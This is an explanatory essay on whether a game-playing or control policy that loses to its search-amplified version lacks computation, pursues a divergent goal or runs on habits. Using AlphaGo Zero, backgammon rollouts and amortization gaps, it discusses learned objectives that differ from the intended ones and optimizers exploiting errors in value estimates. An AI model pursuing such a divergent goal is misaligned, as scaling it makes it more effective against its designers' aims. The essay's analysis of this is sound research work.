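# Telling limited computation from divergent goals when a trained agent plays suboptimally

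## A policy, its amplified version and three explanations of its losses

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The rule is now usually a neural network. Engineers can often build a stronger player from this network, without altering it, by running it many times on the same problem and combining the results. The stronger player then beats the plain network at the task the network was trained for. The plain network may lose because it pursues the right goal with too little computation to reach it, because it pursues a different goal, or because its behaviour is a collection of reflexes that no goal describes well. These cases can look much alike from the outside.

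### A network and a search that play Go

The board game Go illustrates a policy, a reward and a value function. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A Go policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it comes only when the game is over. Before then, a player can judge a position by its value function, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, define as the mean reward from that position if the agent follows its policy from there on. Nobody can compute this mean exactly for Go, so programs learn an estimate.

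A program can already play using only a policy and a value estimate, and search adds lookahead. Game programs have long combined a search function, which simulates how human players think through replies and counter-replies, with an evaluation function that scores each position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The older kind of search tried every move, while Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples promising lines and deliberately skips others.

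AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, puts these parts into a loop. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its single network, which outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. The program learned by self-play (playing both sides of every game), starting from random moves and with no human games to copy.

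Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, following the move with the highest Q + U at each step. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found below that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus leads the search to try moves the network rates highly early on, but it shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice comes to depend mostly on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the averages along the path. The program then picks a move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

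Those visit counts, turned into probabilities π, are usually a much better guide than the network's own p. Training therefore pulls the network towards them. It adjusts the weights to shrink

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term draws the value estimate v towards z, the actual winner of the game, and the other term draws the network's probabilities towards the search's. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. Each round brings only a small gain, as Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, but the gains add up; the first training run went through 4.9 million games in about three days.

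The policy is the network alone, playing its most probable move with no lookahead. Its amplified version is the network together with the search, which rated more than 2,000 points higher in DeepMind's tests on the Elo scale of playing strength.

### Amplification in general

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes a general form of this scheme that is not specific to Go. Calling a weak policy A many times produces a better decision than calling it once, and A is then trained to produce that better decision directly. As A improves, so does its amplified version A⁺, which gives A a better target to train on. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the pair (p, v) and the amplifier is tree search.

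*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives an example outside games. A question-answering system cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but it can say how people measure solubility and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Someone who asks it those smaller questions can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and the repeated calls to the system together make up A⁺. Best-of-many sampling is a cruder counterpart for language models, in which the model writes many answers to one question and a ranking step picks the best.

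The scorer is whatever ranks the options inside the amplified version. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go determine who won a finished game, and v, which was trained to predict actual winners, ranks unfinished ones. The salt-and-sugar case has no such rules. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) say the main difference between their method and similar game-playing methods is that their objective is only implicit in how a human coordinates copies of the model. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But they used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up messier problems.

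According to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) critique of the Go analogy, AlphaGo stays on target only because of the precise, formal loss function at the end of the search, and the repeated calls to the network only make it play better. Christiano's position is fairly close to this. He doubts that tree search for a simple goal in the real world would keep a system aligned, though he thinks that letting a well-disposed policy "think longer" might.

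### Three explanations of the loss

Write G for the intended goal, the outcome that the designers want (in Go, winning), and V_G for a player's average result on it. The observation to explain is then

V_G(A⁺) > V_G(A).

The policy does worse at G than a player made out of the policy. Why?

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones in its self-play games, which Silver and colleagues described as "much like a human beginner". The program was using its full search in those games, so lookahead guided by a value estimate with only three hours of training did not prevent this. Suppose a policy keeps this tendency to the end of its training. It takes stones whenever it can, gives away larger areas of the board in return, and loses to its amplified version.

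The policy may be a **bounded optimizer** of winning, an agent whose choices are best explained as pursuit of a goal under a limit on computation. Captures usually help to win, but a player may have to read twenty moves ahead to notice that this one loses the game, and one pass through a network might not be enough to do that. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, though each step is obvious. Human players learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which would fit this explanation. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising and offer no cause, so the fit is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, extra computation should make the policy drop the captures that lose and keep those that win, and the mistakes that take little reading to discover should disappear first.

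The policy may instead have a **divergent goal**, here capturing stones for its own sake. Captures and wins went together often enough in training that pursuing captures never lost the policy much reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the similar example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors that always happen to be red, and may end up seeking red things. With more computation, a policy that aims at captures should find ones it used to miss, but its winning record would improve only as far as captures win games, and could get worse. This prediction holds only if the added computation serves the policy's own goal. If the added search ranks positions by the rules of Go, the combined player will tend to win more whatever the network aims at.

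The remaining possibility is that the policy is a **bundle of habits**. It has picked up thousands of local responses, such as taking stones whenever it can, and training kept them because on the whole they won games. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected but are not trying to achieve anything. In this case, the policy has no goal that extra computation could help it pursue. Running the network again mostly produces the same responses, and any improvement in the amplified version comes from its search and its scorer. That improvement would probably be uneven, with no single goal on which the policy's own choices get steadily better.

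The line between habits and a bounded optimizer depends on how an optimizer is defined. Hubinger and colleagues define it as a system that internally searches through options and ranks them by an objective it explicitly represents, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, however reliably it keeps water in. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead counts a system as an agent to the extent that "it pursues this goal" predicts its behaviour better than a direct list of inputs and outputs, with simpler descriptions favoured. One of its informal examples is AlphaGo's policy network playing without any search, which can be described either mechanically, as a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, or by saying "it wants to win at the game of go". The paper's actual computations are for a triangle moving among four coloured balloons on a small grid. The short description of the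 network is enough only where the network finds good moves. Explaining the winnable games it loses requires adding an account of its limits, and if that account grows as long as the list of habits, the goal no longer explains anything.

The term "bounded optimizer" here follows the descriptive approach, so a network with no internal search can qualify. The term must also cover networks that play badly, which requires separating skill from goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this by measuring how much better than chance one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal at some level of competence. A mouse that must go left or right for cheese scores 0.69 if it always goes toward the cheese, 0.19 if it does so four times out of five, and 0 if it moves at random. The measure therefore still counts the mouse as pursuing the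 cheese when it sometimes fails. Oddly, it also counts a mouse that always avoids the cheese, which scores 0.69 because its behavior is just as far from random.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) provides a further check, under which a system counts as trying to influence an outcome only if it would adapt its behaviour when circumstances changed. In Go, one could change the scoring so that captures count against the player. A policy that can take in the new rule and aims at winning should then capture less often, at least where the penalty is easy to see, while one that captures by reflex would continue as before.

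### Suboptimal compared with what?

A losing policy can be called suboptimal by quite different standards. One is perfect play. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one whose mapping from observations to actions has the highest expected utility of all possible mappings. This definition ignores limits on computation, so no real program meets it in a game like Go. A program could in principle find the right move by searching to the end of the game, but it would run out of time. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess, where the answer may come 10⁵⁰ times too late. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero is suboptimal even when it uses search.

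Under their alternative, *bounded optimality*, a program is optimal if no other program that its machine can run does better. Formally, it maximizes V(l, M, E) over the programs l that the machine M can execute, where E is the set of environments it will face. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected result under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal even if it plays chess poorly. It could still lose to an amplified version of itself, which in effect has a bigger machine.

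The loss in Go directly measures the gap between the network's play without search and its play with search guided by a value estimate. The best network of its size can still have a large loss, and a mediocre one can have a small loss because search may improve its play very little if its value estimate is very poor.

Bounded optimality, which concerns an agent's results, is also easy to confuse with "bounded optimizer", which is an explanation of its choices. A bundle of habits can be bounded-optimal, because the utility in Russell and Subramanian's definition belongs to the designer and, as they note, the program need not represent it. In their model of a task with a fixed deadline, for example, the best program is a single decision rule, the most accurate one that finishes in time.

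### Why the answer matters

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, reserves the word "aligned" for systems that try to do what their operator wants, so more knowledge or ability makes a system a better assistant without making it more aligned. If the stone-grabbing policy is short of computation, its designers can give it more search, a larger network or longer training, and should expect its successor to grab fewer stones when grabbing loses. If it aims at captures, the same changes will make it capture more skilfully, and the designers have to change what training rewards, for instance by adding many games in which captures lose. If it runs on habits, they need training positions that cover the gaps, and they have little basis for predicting how it will play in positions that the training left out. In Go, a wrong diagnosis leads to some lost games. When a system acts in the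 world, a developer who mistakes a divergent goal for a shortage of computation will scale the system up and make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

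## What it proves when the amplified version wins

Almost every policy would lose to an amplified version of itself, so such a loss reveals little. The reason is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning that gives a way to turn any policy into one that does at least as well. The theorem applies whether the policy aims at the intended goal, aims at something else, or picks its actions at random.

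### The policy improvement theorem

It is easiest to start with a single agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards. Write π for its policy, V^π(s) for the value of state s under π, and Q^π(s, a) for the average total reward if the agent takes action a in s and then goes back to following π. V^π(s) is therefore the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π itself might take. The improved policy π′ takes, in every state, the action with the highest value under the old one:

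π′(s) = argmax_a Q^π(s, a).

According to the theorem, V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state.

The proof changes one move at a time. Suppose the agent uses π′ for its next move only and π for everything after that. It can then expect the largest of the values Q^π(s, a), where π would have got their average, and a maximum is never smaller than an average. Now suppose it uses π′ for two moves before going back to π. The first move is the same as before, and wherever it leads, the argument just given applies to the second move. The same goes for a third move and a fourth, until the agent is using π′ for the whole game, and at no point has its expected total gone down. Written as a chain, and leaving out the discounting that endless tasks require, this is

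V^π(s) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) = E[r + V^π(s₁)] ≤ E[r + Q^π(s₁, π′(s₁))] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s),

where r is the reward for the first move and s₁ is the state it leads to.

The theorem guarantees only that π′ is no worse than π. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also shows that if π′ is exactly as good as π in every state, then π was already optimal. So if π is not optimal, π′ is strictly better in at least one state.

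Applying the theorem requires knowing only how π acts and how much reward follows. The reward can be any quantity one chooses, and need not be the one π was trained on. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) applied the idea to backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, and wrote of their starting policy, P, that "we do not care how P is defined or was derived". For each legal move, their program played out the rest of the game many times, with P choosing for both sides, and averaged the results. It then made the move with the best average. The averages from these simulated games, called rollouts, estimate the exact values in the theorem.

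### Playing against a frozen copy

An opponent whose policy never changes is part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. So if one player in a two-player game is a frozen copy of π, the other faces a one-player problem, and the theorem applies.

Let u(x, y) denote the average result of player x against player y. If the game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and symmetric (both sides start on equal terms, as in Go when the players draw lots for colour), then u(π, π) = 0, because no player can come out ahead of itself, and the theorem gives u(π′, π) ≥ 0. A single round of improvement may only produce a tie, since the better moves may lie in positions that the game never reaches. But the step can be repeated against the same frozen π, and the process stops only at a best reply to π, a player that does as well against π as any player can. So exact improvement, carried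 through to the end, beats π unless π is already a best reply to itself.

If a policy is a best reply to itself, no opponent beats it on average. In Go, that would be perfect play. Losing to the amplified version therefore shows that the policy doesn't play perfectly, which hardly anyone would have claimed for a network playing without search. The loss doesn't rule out a policy that optimizes for winning with limited computation, a policy with a divergent goal or a bundle of habits, since all three can fall short of perfect play.

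The opposite inference fails too, because a policy can be unbeatable without having a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks among the three options at random, with equal probability, has no goal, but it breaks even on average against every opponent, however much search the opponent does.

### When the guarantee holds

Real programs work with estimated values. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best action. The step therefore still helps wherever the best action beats the policy's average by more than 2ε. Finding the best action takes many simulations when the actions are close in value. A backgammon player chooses among about 20 legal moves, and Tesauro and Galperin found that the candidates often differ by only about 0.01 points in expected result, while each game is won or lost by at least one point. They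 estimated that picking the best move would take 10,000 or more simulated games per candidate. Dropping hopeless candidates early cut the total for all candidates to tens of thousands of games, which still required about a million decisions by P for each move played.

With fewer simulations, the improvement is only probable. *AlphaRank* (2024), which studies how to find the best of several options from noisy samples, derives a lower bound on that probability and finds that it depends strongly on the starting policy, because a better policy gives more reliable estimates. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) proves the improvement property for rollouts with one or more steps of lookahead, but notes that performance need not keep rising as the lookahead gets longer.

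The scorer doesn't have to be right every time, though. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that a weaker condition is enough in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, which studies language-model agents for which a second, stronger model picks each step from several candidates. The advantage of an action, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is the amount by which it beats what π would have got on average. The new player does at least as well as π if the actions it chooses have an average advantage of zero or more over the states it visits, because the advantages along the way add up to the whole difference between the two players. A scorer that gains 0.02 on each of twenty moves and loses 0.3 on another still comes out 0.1 ahead.

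The simple proof of the theorem doesn't cover tree search of the AlphaGo Zero kind, because the simulated opponent also benefits from the search instead of staying frozen at π. Experiments show the same pattern, though. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) applied several kinds of search to six networks for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Each search used the network's own value estimate as the scorer, and every kind beat the plain network. Tree search added between 123 and 481 Elo points. Three of the networks were snapshots from one training run, and the gain from tree search shrank from 481 points near the start to 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end.

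An amplified agent can beat the original without playing better against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a player that always chooses rock is to always choose paper, which wins every round. But against a third player that always chooses scissors, the rock player wins every round and the paper player loses every round. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Against six copies of a network that imitates human players, a search agent called BRBot (for "best response") scored 69 per cent, while another agent, SearchBot, scored 53 per cent. Yet BRBot scored only 11 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, below the roughly 14 per cent expected if they were equally strong.

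In backgammon, the improvement did carry over. Tesauro and Galperin tested three small networks trained on expert play, with and without rollouts, against TD-Gammon, a much stronger neural-network program playing without lookahead. The weakest network lost by 0.65 points per game without rollouts and by 0.02 with them. The best went from losing by 0.32 to winning by 0.04. So rollouts can produce a generally stronger player, but this depends on the game and the opponents, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

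### How the goal gets in

The inference from the win to the policy's goal can seem almost automatic. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The amplified version wins more often than the policy.
2. The amplified version contains nothing but the policy, which it runs many times.
3. So the policy was already aiming to win and only lacked the computation.

We can often infer people's goals from what they do with more time to think. If a chess player finds a better move with ten extra minutes, it is reasonable to infer that she wanted to win all along, because she judged the extra lines by her own standards. In an amplified policy, the standards used to judge the extra lines may not be the policy's own. Measurements usually show that the amplified version wins, but it is a mistake to claim that it contains nothing but the policy.

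Besides P, the backgammon program contained the rules of the game, a count of the points at the end and an instruction to make the move with the highest average. P determined how the simulated games went, but had no influence on which outcomes counted as good. If the program negated the points, the same procedure with the same P would produce a player that is better at losing. The argument above would then also imply that P was aiming to lose.

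The amplified player depends on the scorer as well as the policy. For example, search on top of a Go network could rank positions by captured stones instead of by the chance of winning. The plain network would then probably capture fewer stones than its amplified version, but that would not be evidence that it had been trying to capture stones.

This objection also applies to AlphaGo Zero, even though part of its scorer, the value estimate v, sits inside the network and might be counted as part of the policy. The value estimate only forecasts who will win, and a network can do that well while its other output, the probabilities used to pick moves, serves some other purpose. There are good reasons to think that AlphaGo Zero's move probabilities do serve winning, mainly that training fitted them to the results of a search for wins. But those reasons come from how DeepMind trained the network,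 and they would be just as good if nobody had ever played the network against its amplified version.

### Two actions and three agents

An invented example shows how much depends on the scorer. An agent chooses between two actions, and everything after the choice is forced. Action a gives 3 coins and a 0.4 chance of winning, while action b gives 1 coin and a 0.7 chance of winning. The designers want the agent to win.

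Three agents face this choice. The first, a short-sighted winner, wants to win but can't calculate to the end of the line of play. It quickly estimates the chance of winning after a at 0.8, so it takes a. The second, a coin collector, takes a because 3 coins are more than 1. The third, a random player, takes each action half the time and so wins with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55.

| Agent | On its own | With search scored on winning | With search scored on its own evaluation |
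|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted winner | a, wins 0.4 | b, wins 0.7 | b, wins 0.7 |
| Coin collector | a, wins 0.4 | b, wins 0.7 | a, wins 0.4 |
| Random player | a or b, wins 0.55 | b, wins 0.7 | no evaluation to use |

Search scored on winning follows both lines to the end, finds values of 0.4 and 0.7, and chooses b for all three agents. Each agent does worse than its amplified version, but the three amplified versions are identical, so their play can't show which agent was amplified. The size of the improvement doesn't distinguish the short-sighted winner from the coin collector either, because it is 0.3 for both.

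The agents choose differently only when the search uses their own evaluations. More computation then lets the short-sighted winner see, at the end of the line of play, that a gives a 0.4 chance of winning, and it corrects its mistake by switching to b. The coin collector sees 3 coins against 1, as it expected, and stays with a, which was not a mistake by its own standard.

The example is simpler than real cases. It assumes that one can find the agent's evaluation and apply it to new positions, which may not be possible for a network that only outputs moves. A language model that chooses among its own answers does use its own judgement, although whoever wrote the prompt told it to choose the best one. The example also assumes that the short-sighted winner judges the final position correctly once it gets there. If it didn't, it would stay with a and look just like the coin collector. An agent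 with a fixed habit of taking a would also stay with a, though swapping the outcomes of the two actions could reveal the habit.

### Random players and imitators

Tesauro and Galperin tested a real random player in backgammon. They collected about 800 test positions and used long TD-Gammon rollouts to measure how many points a player gave up per move, on average, compared with the best choice. A player that moved at random gave up 0.330 points per move. When it chose its moves using rollouts in which both sides moved at random, it gave up only 0.131. A random player has neither a goal nor an evaluation, so the improvement came entirely from simulating games and counting the points at the end. Such rollouts help because a good position wins more often than a bad one even when both players move at random.

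The improved random player was still poor. Its error per move was about twice that of the weakest of the three small networks without search, and Tesauro and Galperin thought that network was probably about equal to a human beginner. They also note that there is no theoretical figure for how much a step of improvement should gain, and they were surprised by how much theirs did. Rollouts cut the error by a factor of between 3.2 and 3.9 for the three networks, and by 2.5 for the random player. Someone trying to infer the policy's goal from the size of the gap would have no baseline to compare it with.

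Networks trained by imitation are a harder case, because they make sensible moves. Jacob and colleagues used networks trained to predict human moves. For chess, they used Maia1900, which learned from roughly 10 million online games between players rated 1900 to 1999. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games. They added a small tree search to each network, with 50 simulations per move, and played the version with search against the plain network in matches of 1,000 games.

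One setting controls how closely the search sticks to the network's move probabilities. At the strongest setting Jacob and colleagues tried, the version with search won 72.2 per cent of the points against the plain network in chess and 73.2 per cent in Go. At the weakest, where the search relies most on estimated values, it won 94.4 and 96.4 per cent. Both sides picked their moves partly at random, so the plain network may have lost some games through random bad moves. The researchers therefore repeated the matches with both sides keeping closer to their most probable moves. The lowest scores fell to 62.4 per cent in chess and 63.3 in Go, but the highest hardly changed, at 94.7 and 97.0.

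The values that guided these searches came from a second output of each network. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the value output that came with Maia1900. For Go, they trained the value output on the results of the human games, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They trained the move output only to match the professionals' moves, never rewarding it for a win, so the Go search got its information about winning from the value output.

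The win rates don't support the claim that the imitators aim to win, even in a limited way, because one would also expect search to beat a network that copies moves without serving any goal. The claim may still be fair, since the people they copy were trying to win.

Another result from the same experiments is more direct evidence about goals, though about those of the human players. Search with a moderate weight on the values also made the networks better at predicting human moves. Maia1900 matched 53.2 per cent of the moves of players at its own level without search and 54.3 per cent with it, and the Go network went from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. In chess, the improvement was larger for stronger players and tended to be larger in games with more time on the clock. This is what one would expect if people plan ahead to win and the networks had captured only part of that planning. At the setting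 that won the most games, though, search made the predictions worse than the plain network's, at 52.4 per cent in chess and 57.1 per cent in Go.

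## The amortization gap

A network that answers in one pass usually does worse than a slower procedure that works out each case separately. The amortization gap is the difference in performance between them. Search in Go is one such slower procedure, so the gap helps explain why a policy loses to its search-amplified version, and it quantifies the loss. But the gap measures a shortage of computation only under conditions that often don't hold in practice.

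### Two gaps in a variational autoencoder

The term "amortization gap" comes from research on models that generate images. A variational autoencoder contains a decoder, a network that turns a short list of hidden numbers, z, into an image, x. Training also requires working out which values of z could have produced a given image. The exact answer is a probability distribution, p(z|x), but computing it means adding up over every possible z, which takes far too long. The model therefore uses an approximation, q(z|x), from a simple family of distributions, Q. A common choice for Q gives each hidden number a bell curve with its own mean and variance.

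A programmer could find the best means and variances for each image separately by adjusting them step by step. Variational autoencoders instead use a second network, the encoder, which outputs the means and variances for any image in a single pass. Training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but that computation is amortized, or spread, over all the images the encoder then processes.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated two ways in which this shortcut loses accuracy. The score of an approximation is

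L[q] = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the image, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the exact distribution. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so L[q] can never exceed log p(x). Let q* be the member of Q with the highest score for the image in question. The encoder's total shortfall is then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

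The first bracket is the **approximation gap**, which arises because even the best bell curve may have the wrong shape. The second is the **amortization gap**, which arises because the encoder doesn't find the best bell curve.

Cremer and colleagues measured the two gaps by optimizing q separately for each of 1,000 training images and comparing the result with the encoder's output. For pictures of handwritten digits, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) and the amortization gap was 1.34. For pictures of clothing, the gaps were 3.06 and 4.22. For simplified colour photographs, where they could use only 100 images, the gaps were 14.75 and 37.47. Amortization accounted for about half of the total gap on the easiest images and almost three quarters on the hardest.

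### The same split for a policy

A policy network resembles the encoder, since it outputs a move for any position in one pass, and search resembles the separate optimization. Write J* for the best result any player could get, J_S for the result of the network with search and J_N for the result of the network alone. Then

J* − J_N = (J* − J_S) + (J_S − J_N).

Suppose that, against a fixed opponent, a perfect player would win 90% of games, the network with search wins 80%, and the network alone wins 60%. The network alone falls 30 percentage points short of perfect play. Search recovers 20 of those points, which correspond to the amortization gap, and the other 10 remain even with search.

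The comparison isn't exact. In the autoencoder, q* is by definition the best member of its family, so the amortization gap is fixed and can't be negative, but J_S depends on the search used. If doubling the number of simulations raised J_S to 0.85, the second term would grow from 0.20 to 0.25 although the network hadn't changed. A bad search could even make the term negative.

Two searches can also differ in how they turn the same estimates into moves. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, derive a rule for the case where the estimates contain errors. It multiplies each action's estimated advantage by

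τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² is how widely true advantages vary. Say that a search estimates the advantage of one move at 0.10 and of another at 0.08. If σ² equals τ² for the first move and is a ninth of τ² for the second, the corrected advantages are 0.05 and 0.072. A search that takes the highest estimate plays the first move, while the corrected rule favours the second, provided that the network rated both equally likely. Oren and colleagues report that their rule improved aggregate performance in experiments that included an AlphaZero-style program for chess and small-board Go. An amortization gap for a policy is therefore always a gap relative to a particular search.

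A more serious condition is that the network and the search must serve the same goal for J_S − J_N to measure a policy's limited computation. The autoencoder meets this condition because the same score L ranks both the encoder's output and the optimized answer, and training pushes the encoder towards a high L.

A third player makes the dependence explicit. Let J_C be the win rate of a player that pursues the network's own goal, whatever it is, with as much computation as the search uses. Then

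J_S − J_N = (J_S − J_C) + (J_C − J_N).

The first term is the part of the gap caused by a different goal, and the second is the part caused by too little computation. If the network aims to win, J_C equals J_S, and the whole 0.20 comes from too little computation. If it aims to capture stones, J_C might be 0.55, because a player that is better at capturing gives away more of the board. The different goal then adds 0.25 to the gap and the limited computation subtracts 0.05, so the measured gap is still 0.20.

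Nobody can measure J_C without first knowing the network's goal, and if the network is a bundle of habits, the third player has no goal to pursue. So this equation shows what the amortization gap would have to exclude, but we can't use it to diagnose a policy.

### Optimizing a policy's own training objective

One experiment comes close to satisfying the condition about goals, because the network and the slower procedure work on the same objective. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, studied policies that control simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper. For each state, a policy network outputs a mean and a variance for every joint's action. Training adjusts the network to increase

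J = E[Q(s, a)] − α · KL(π ‖ p),

where Q is a learned estimate of the total future reward, and the KL term, weighted by α, discourages the policy from straying too far from a reference distribution p. In these experiments p was uniform, so the term in effect rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The amortization gap is the difference in J between the network's output and the best mean and variance for that state.

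The researchers took 100 states the policy had visited. Starting from the network's output in each state, they adjusted the means and variances in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increased J. They used the total increase as their estimate of the gap, and it was small compared with J itself.

Marino and colleagues then had the robots act on outputs that had been adjusted 50 times per decision, and saw no noticeable difference in performance. They also trained a second kind of network, which refines its own output over five rounds, and gave it five more rounds at test time. J rose again, but performance generally didn't, and it fell slightly on two of the robots. They attribute this to errors in Q. An optimizer can raise J by finding actions whose value Q overestimates, and these don't earn more reward in the simulator.

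Closing the gap in J therefore barely advanced the intended goal. Looking only at the robots' rewards would hide the amortization gap, and looking only at J would suggest that extra computation helps these policies. Extra optimization during training was more useful because it led the robots to try actions that Q rated highly, and the results could correct Q.

Marino and colleagues also point out that a one-pass network can't adapt if its objective changes, because it receives information about the objective only through training. Their self-refining network receives that information while it is choosing, and it kept working when they swapped in a different value estimate. This limits what one can learn from testing whether a policy adapts to changed rules, since a one-pass network may fail to adapt only because its input doesn't include the change.

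### How much search adds to a trained network

AlphaGo Zero's search added more than 2,000 Elo points to its network. According to the standard formula, a player rated D points below another wins a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of their games, so a difference of 2,000 points means about one win in 100,000. (This is an extrapolation from ratings, and nobody counted that many games.) The same rating difference can correspond to very different win rates, depending on the opponent. Against an opponent rated 400 points below the plain network, the network would win 91 per cent of its games and the version with search practically all of them, a gap of 0.09. Against an opponent rated halfway between the two, the gap would be 0.99.

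The gap also varies a lot between tasks, even for the same kind of program. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plans with a learned model instead of the actual rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tested trained MuZero networks with different amounts of search. The Go network had trained with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and its play kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds, a hundred times as long.

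MuZero trained on 57 Atari games with 50 simulations per move. When it was given more search after training, its average score rose only slightly, levelled off at around 100 simulations, and then declined a little. The network also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. MuZero's developers suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

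The researchers looked more closely at one of these games, Ms. Pacman. At every stage of training, the version with search scored higher than the network alone, but the difference was much smaller than in Go. They think search helps most in games that demand precise planning, and that MuZero's model may be less accurate for Atari games.

The differences between the games explain this result well enough. DeepMind used much the same training method for both, so it would be strange if MuZero's goals were closer to the intended ones in Ms. Pacman than in Go.

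### A network that predicts the search

The training target also complicates the Go comparison. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all train the network's move probabilities to match the search's choices, so the network is trained to predict what the search would play, not to find the move that gives it the best chance if it has to play the rest of the game without search.

The best move for a player that will keep searching can differ from the best move for the network alone. Suppose a position offers a sharp move and a quiet one. The sharp move wins 90% of the time if the player keeps searching, but only 30% if the network has to find the follow-up alone. The quiet move wins 70% of the time either way. The search plays the sharp move, so training teaches the network to play it too, and without search the network wins 30% of the time.

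The measured gap is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Two thirds of it, 0.4, would disappear if the network played the quiet move, which takes no extra computation, so this part of the gap isn't due to a shortage of computation in the usual sense. The network's choice does serve something other than winning unaided, but this isn't a very alarming divergent goal, since the network is copying a search for wins.

To measure how much this matters in real programs, one could take a trained network, keep its size fixed and train it further on games that it plays without search. Any improvement would show how much of the original gap came from the training target. The policies in the robot experiments don't have this problem, because their training increases the objective directly.

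### Size, training, unfamiliar positions and bad values

Even when the goal and the training target are right, an amortization gap can have several causes that call for different remedies. The most obvious is that the network is too small. Cremer and colleagues fixed a decoder for handwritten digits, so that the exact answers stayed the same, and trained an encoder with no hidden layers. Its amortization gap was 43.22 nats, while its approximation gap was 1.91. In another test, they widened the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500, and the amortization gap for pictures of clothing fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

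These figures are for images the encoder had trained on. On new images, a larger encoder did clearly worse than a smaller one with a more flexible family of distributions, although the two models assigned similar probabilities to the images. The larger encoder had overfitted its training data. Adding capacity can therefore shrink the gap in familiar cases while leaving it large in unfamiliar ones.

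Incomplete training is another cause of the gap, and may explain why the Hex networks in the previous section gained less from tree search as they trained. But training doesn't always close the gap. In Go, MuZero continued to gain from longer searches throughout training, perhaps because the network and the search it imitates improve together.

These causes are usually hard to tell apart because nobody knows the best move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) avoided this difficulty in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* by using two games in which a computer can calculate perfect play. One was Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, where players take turns picking a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

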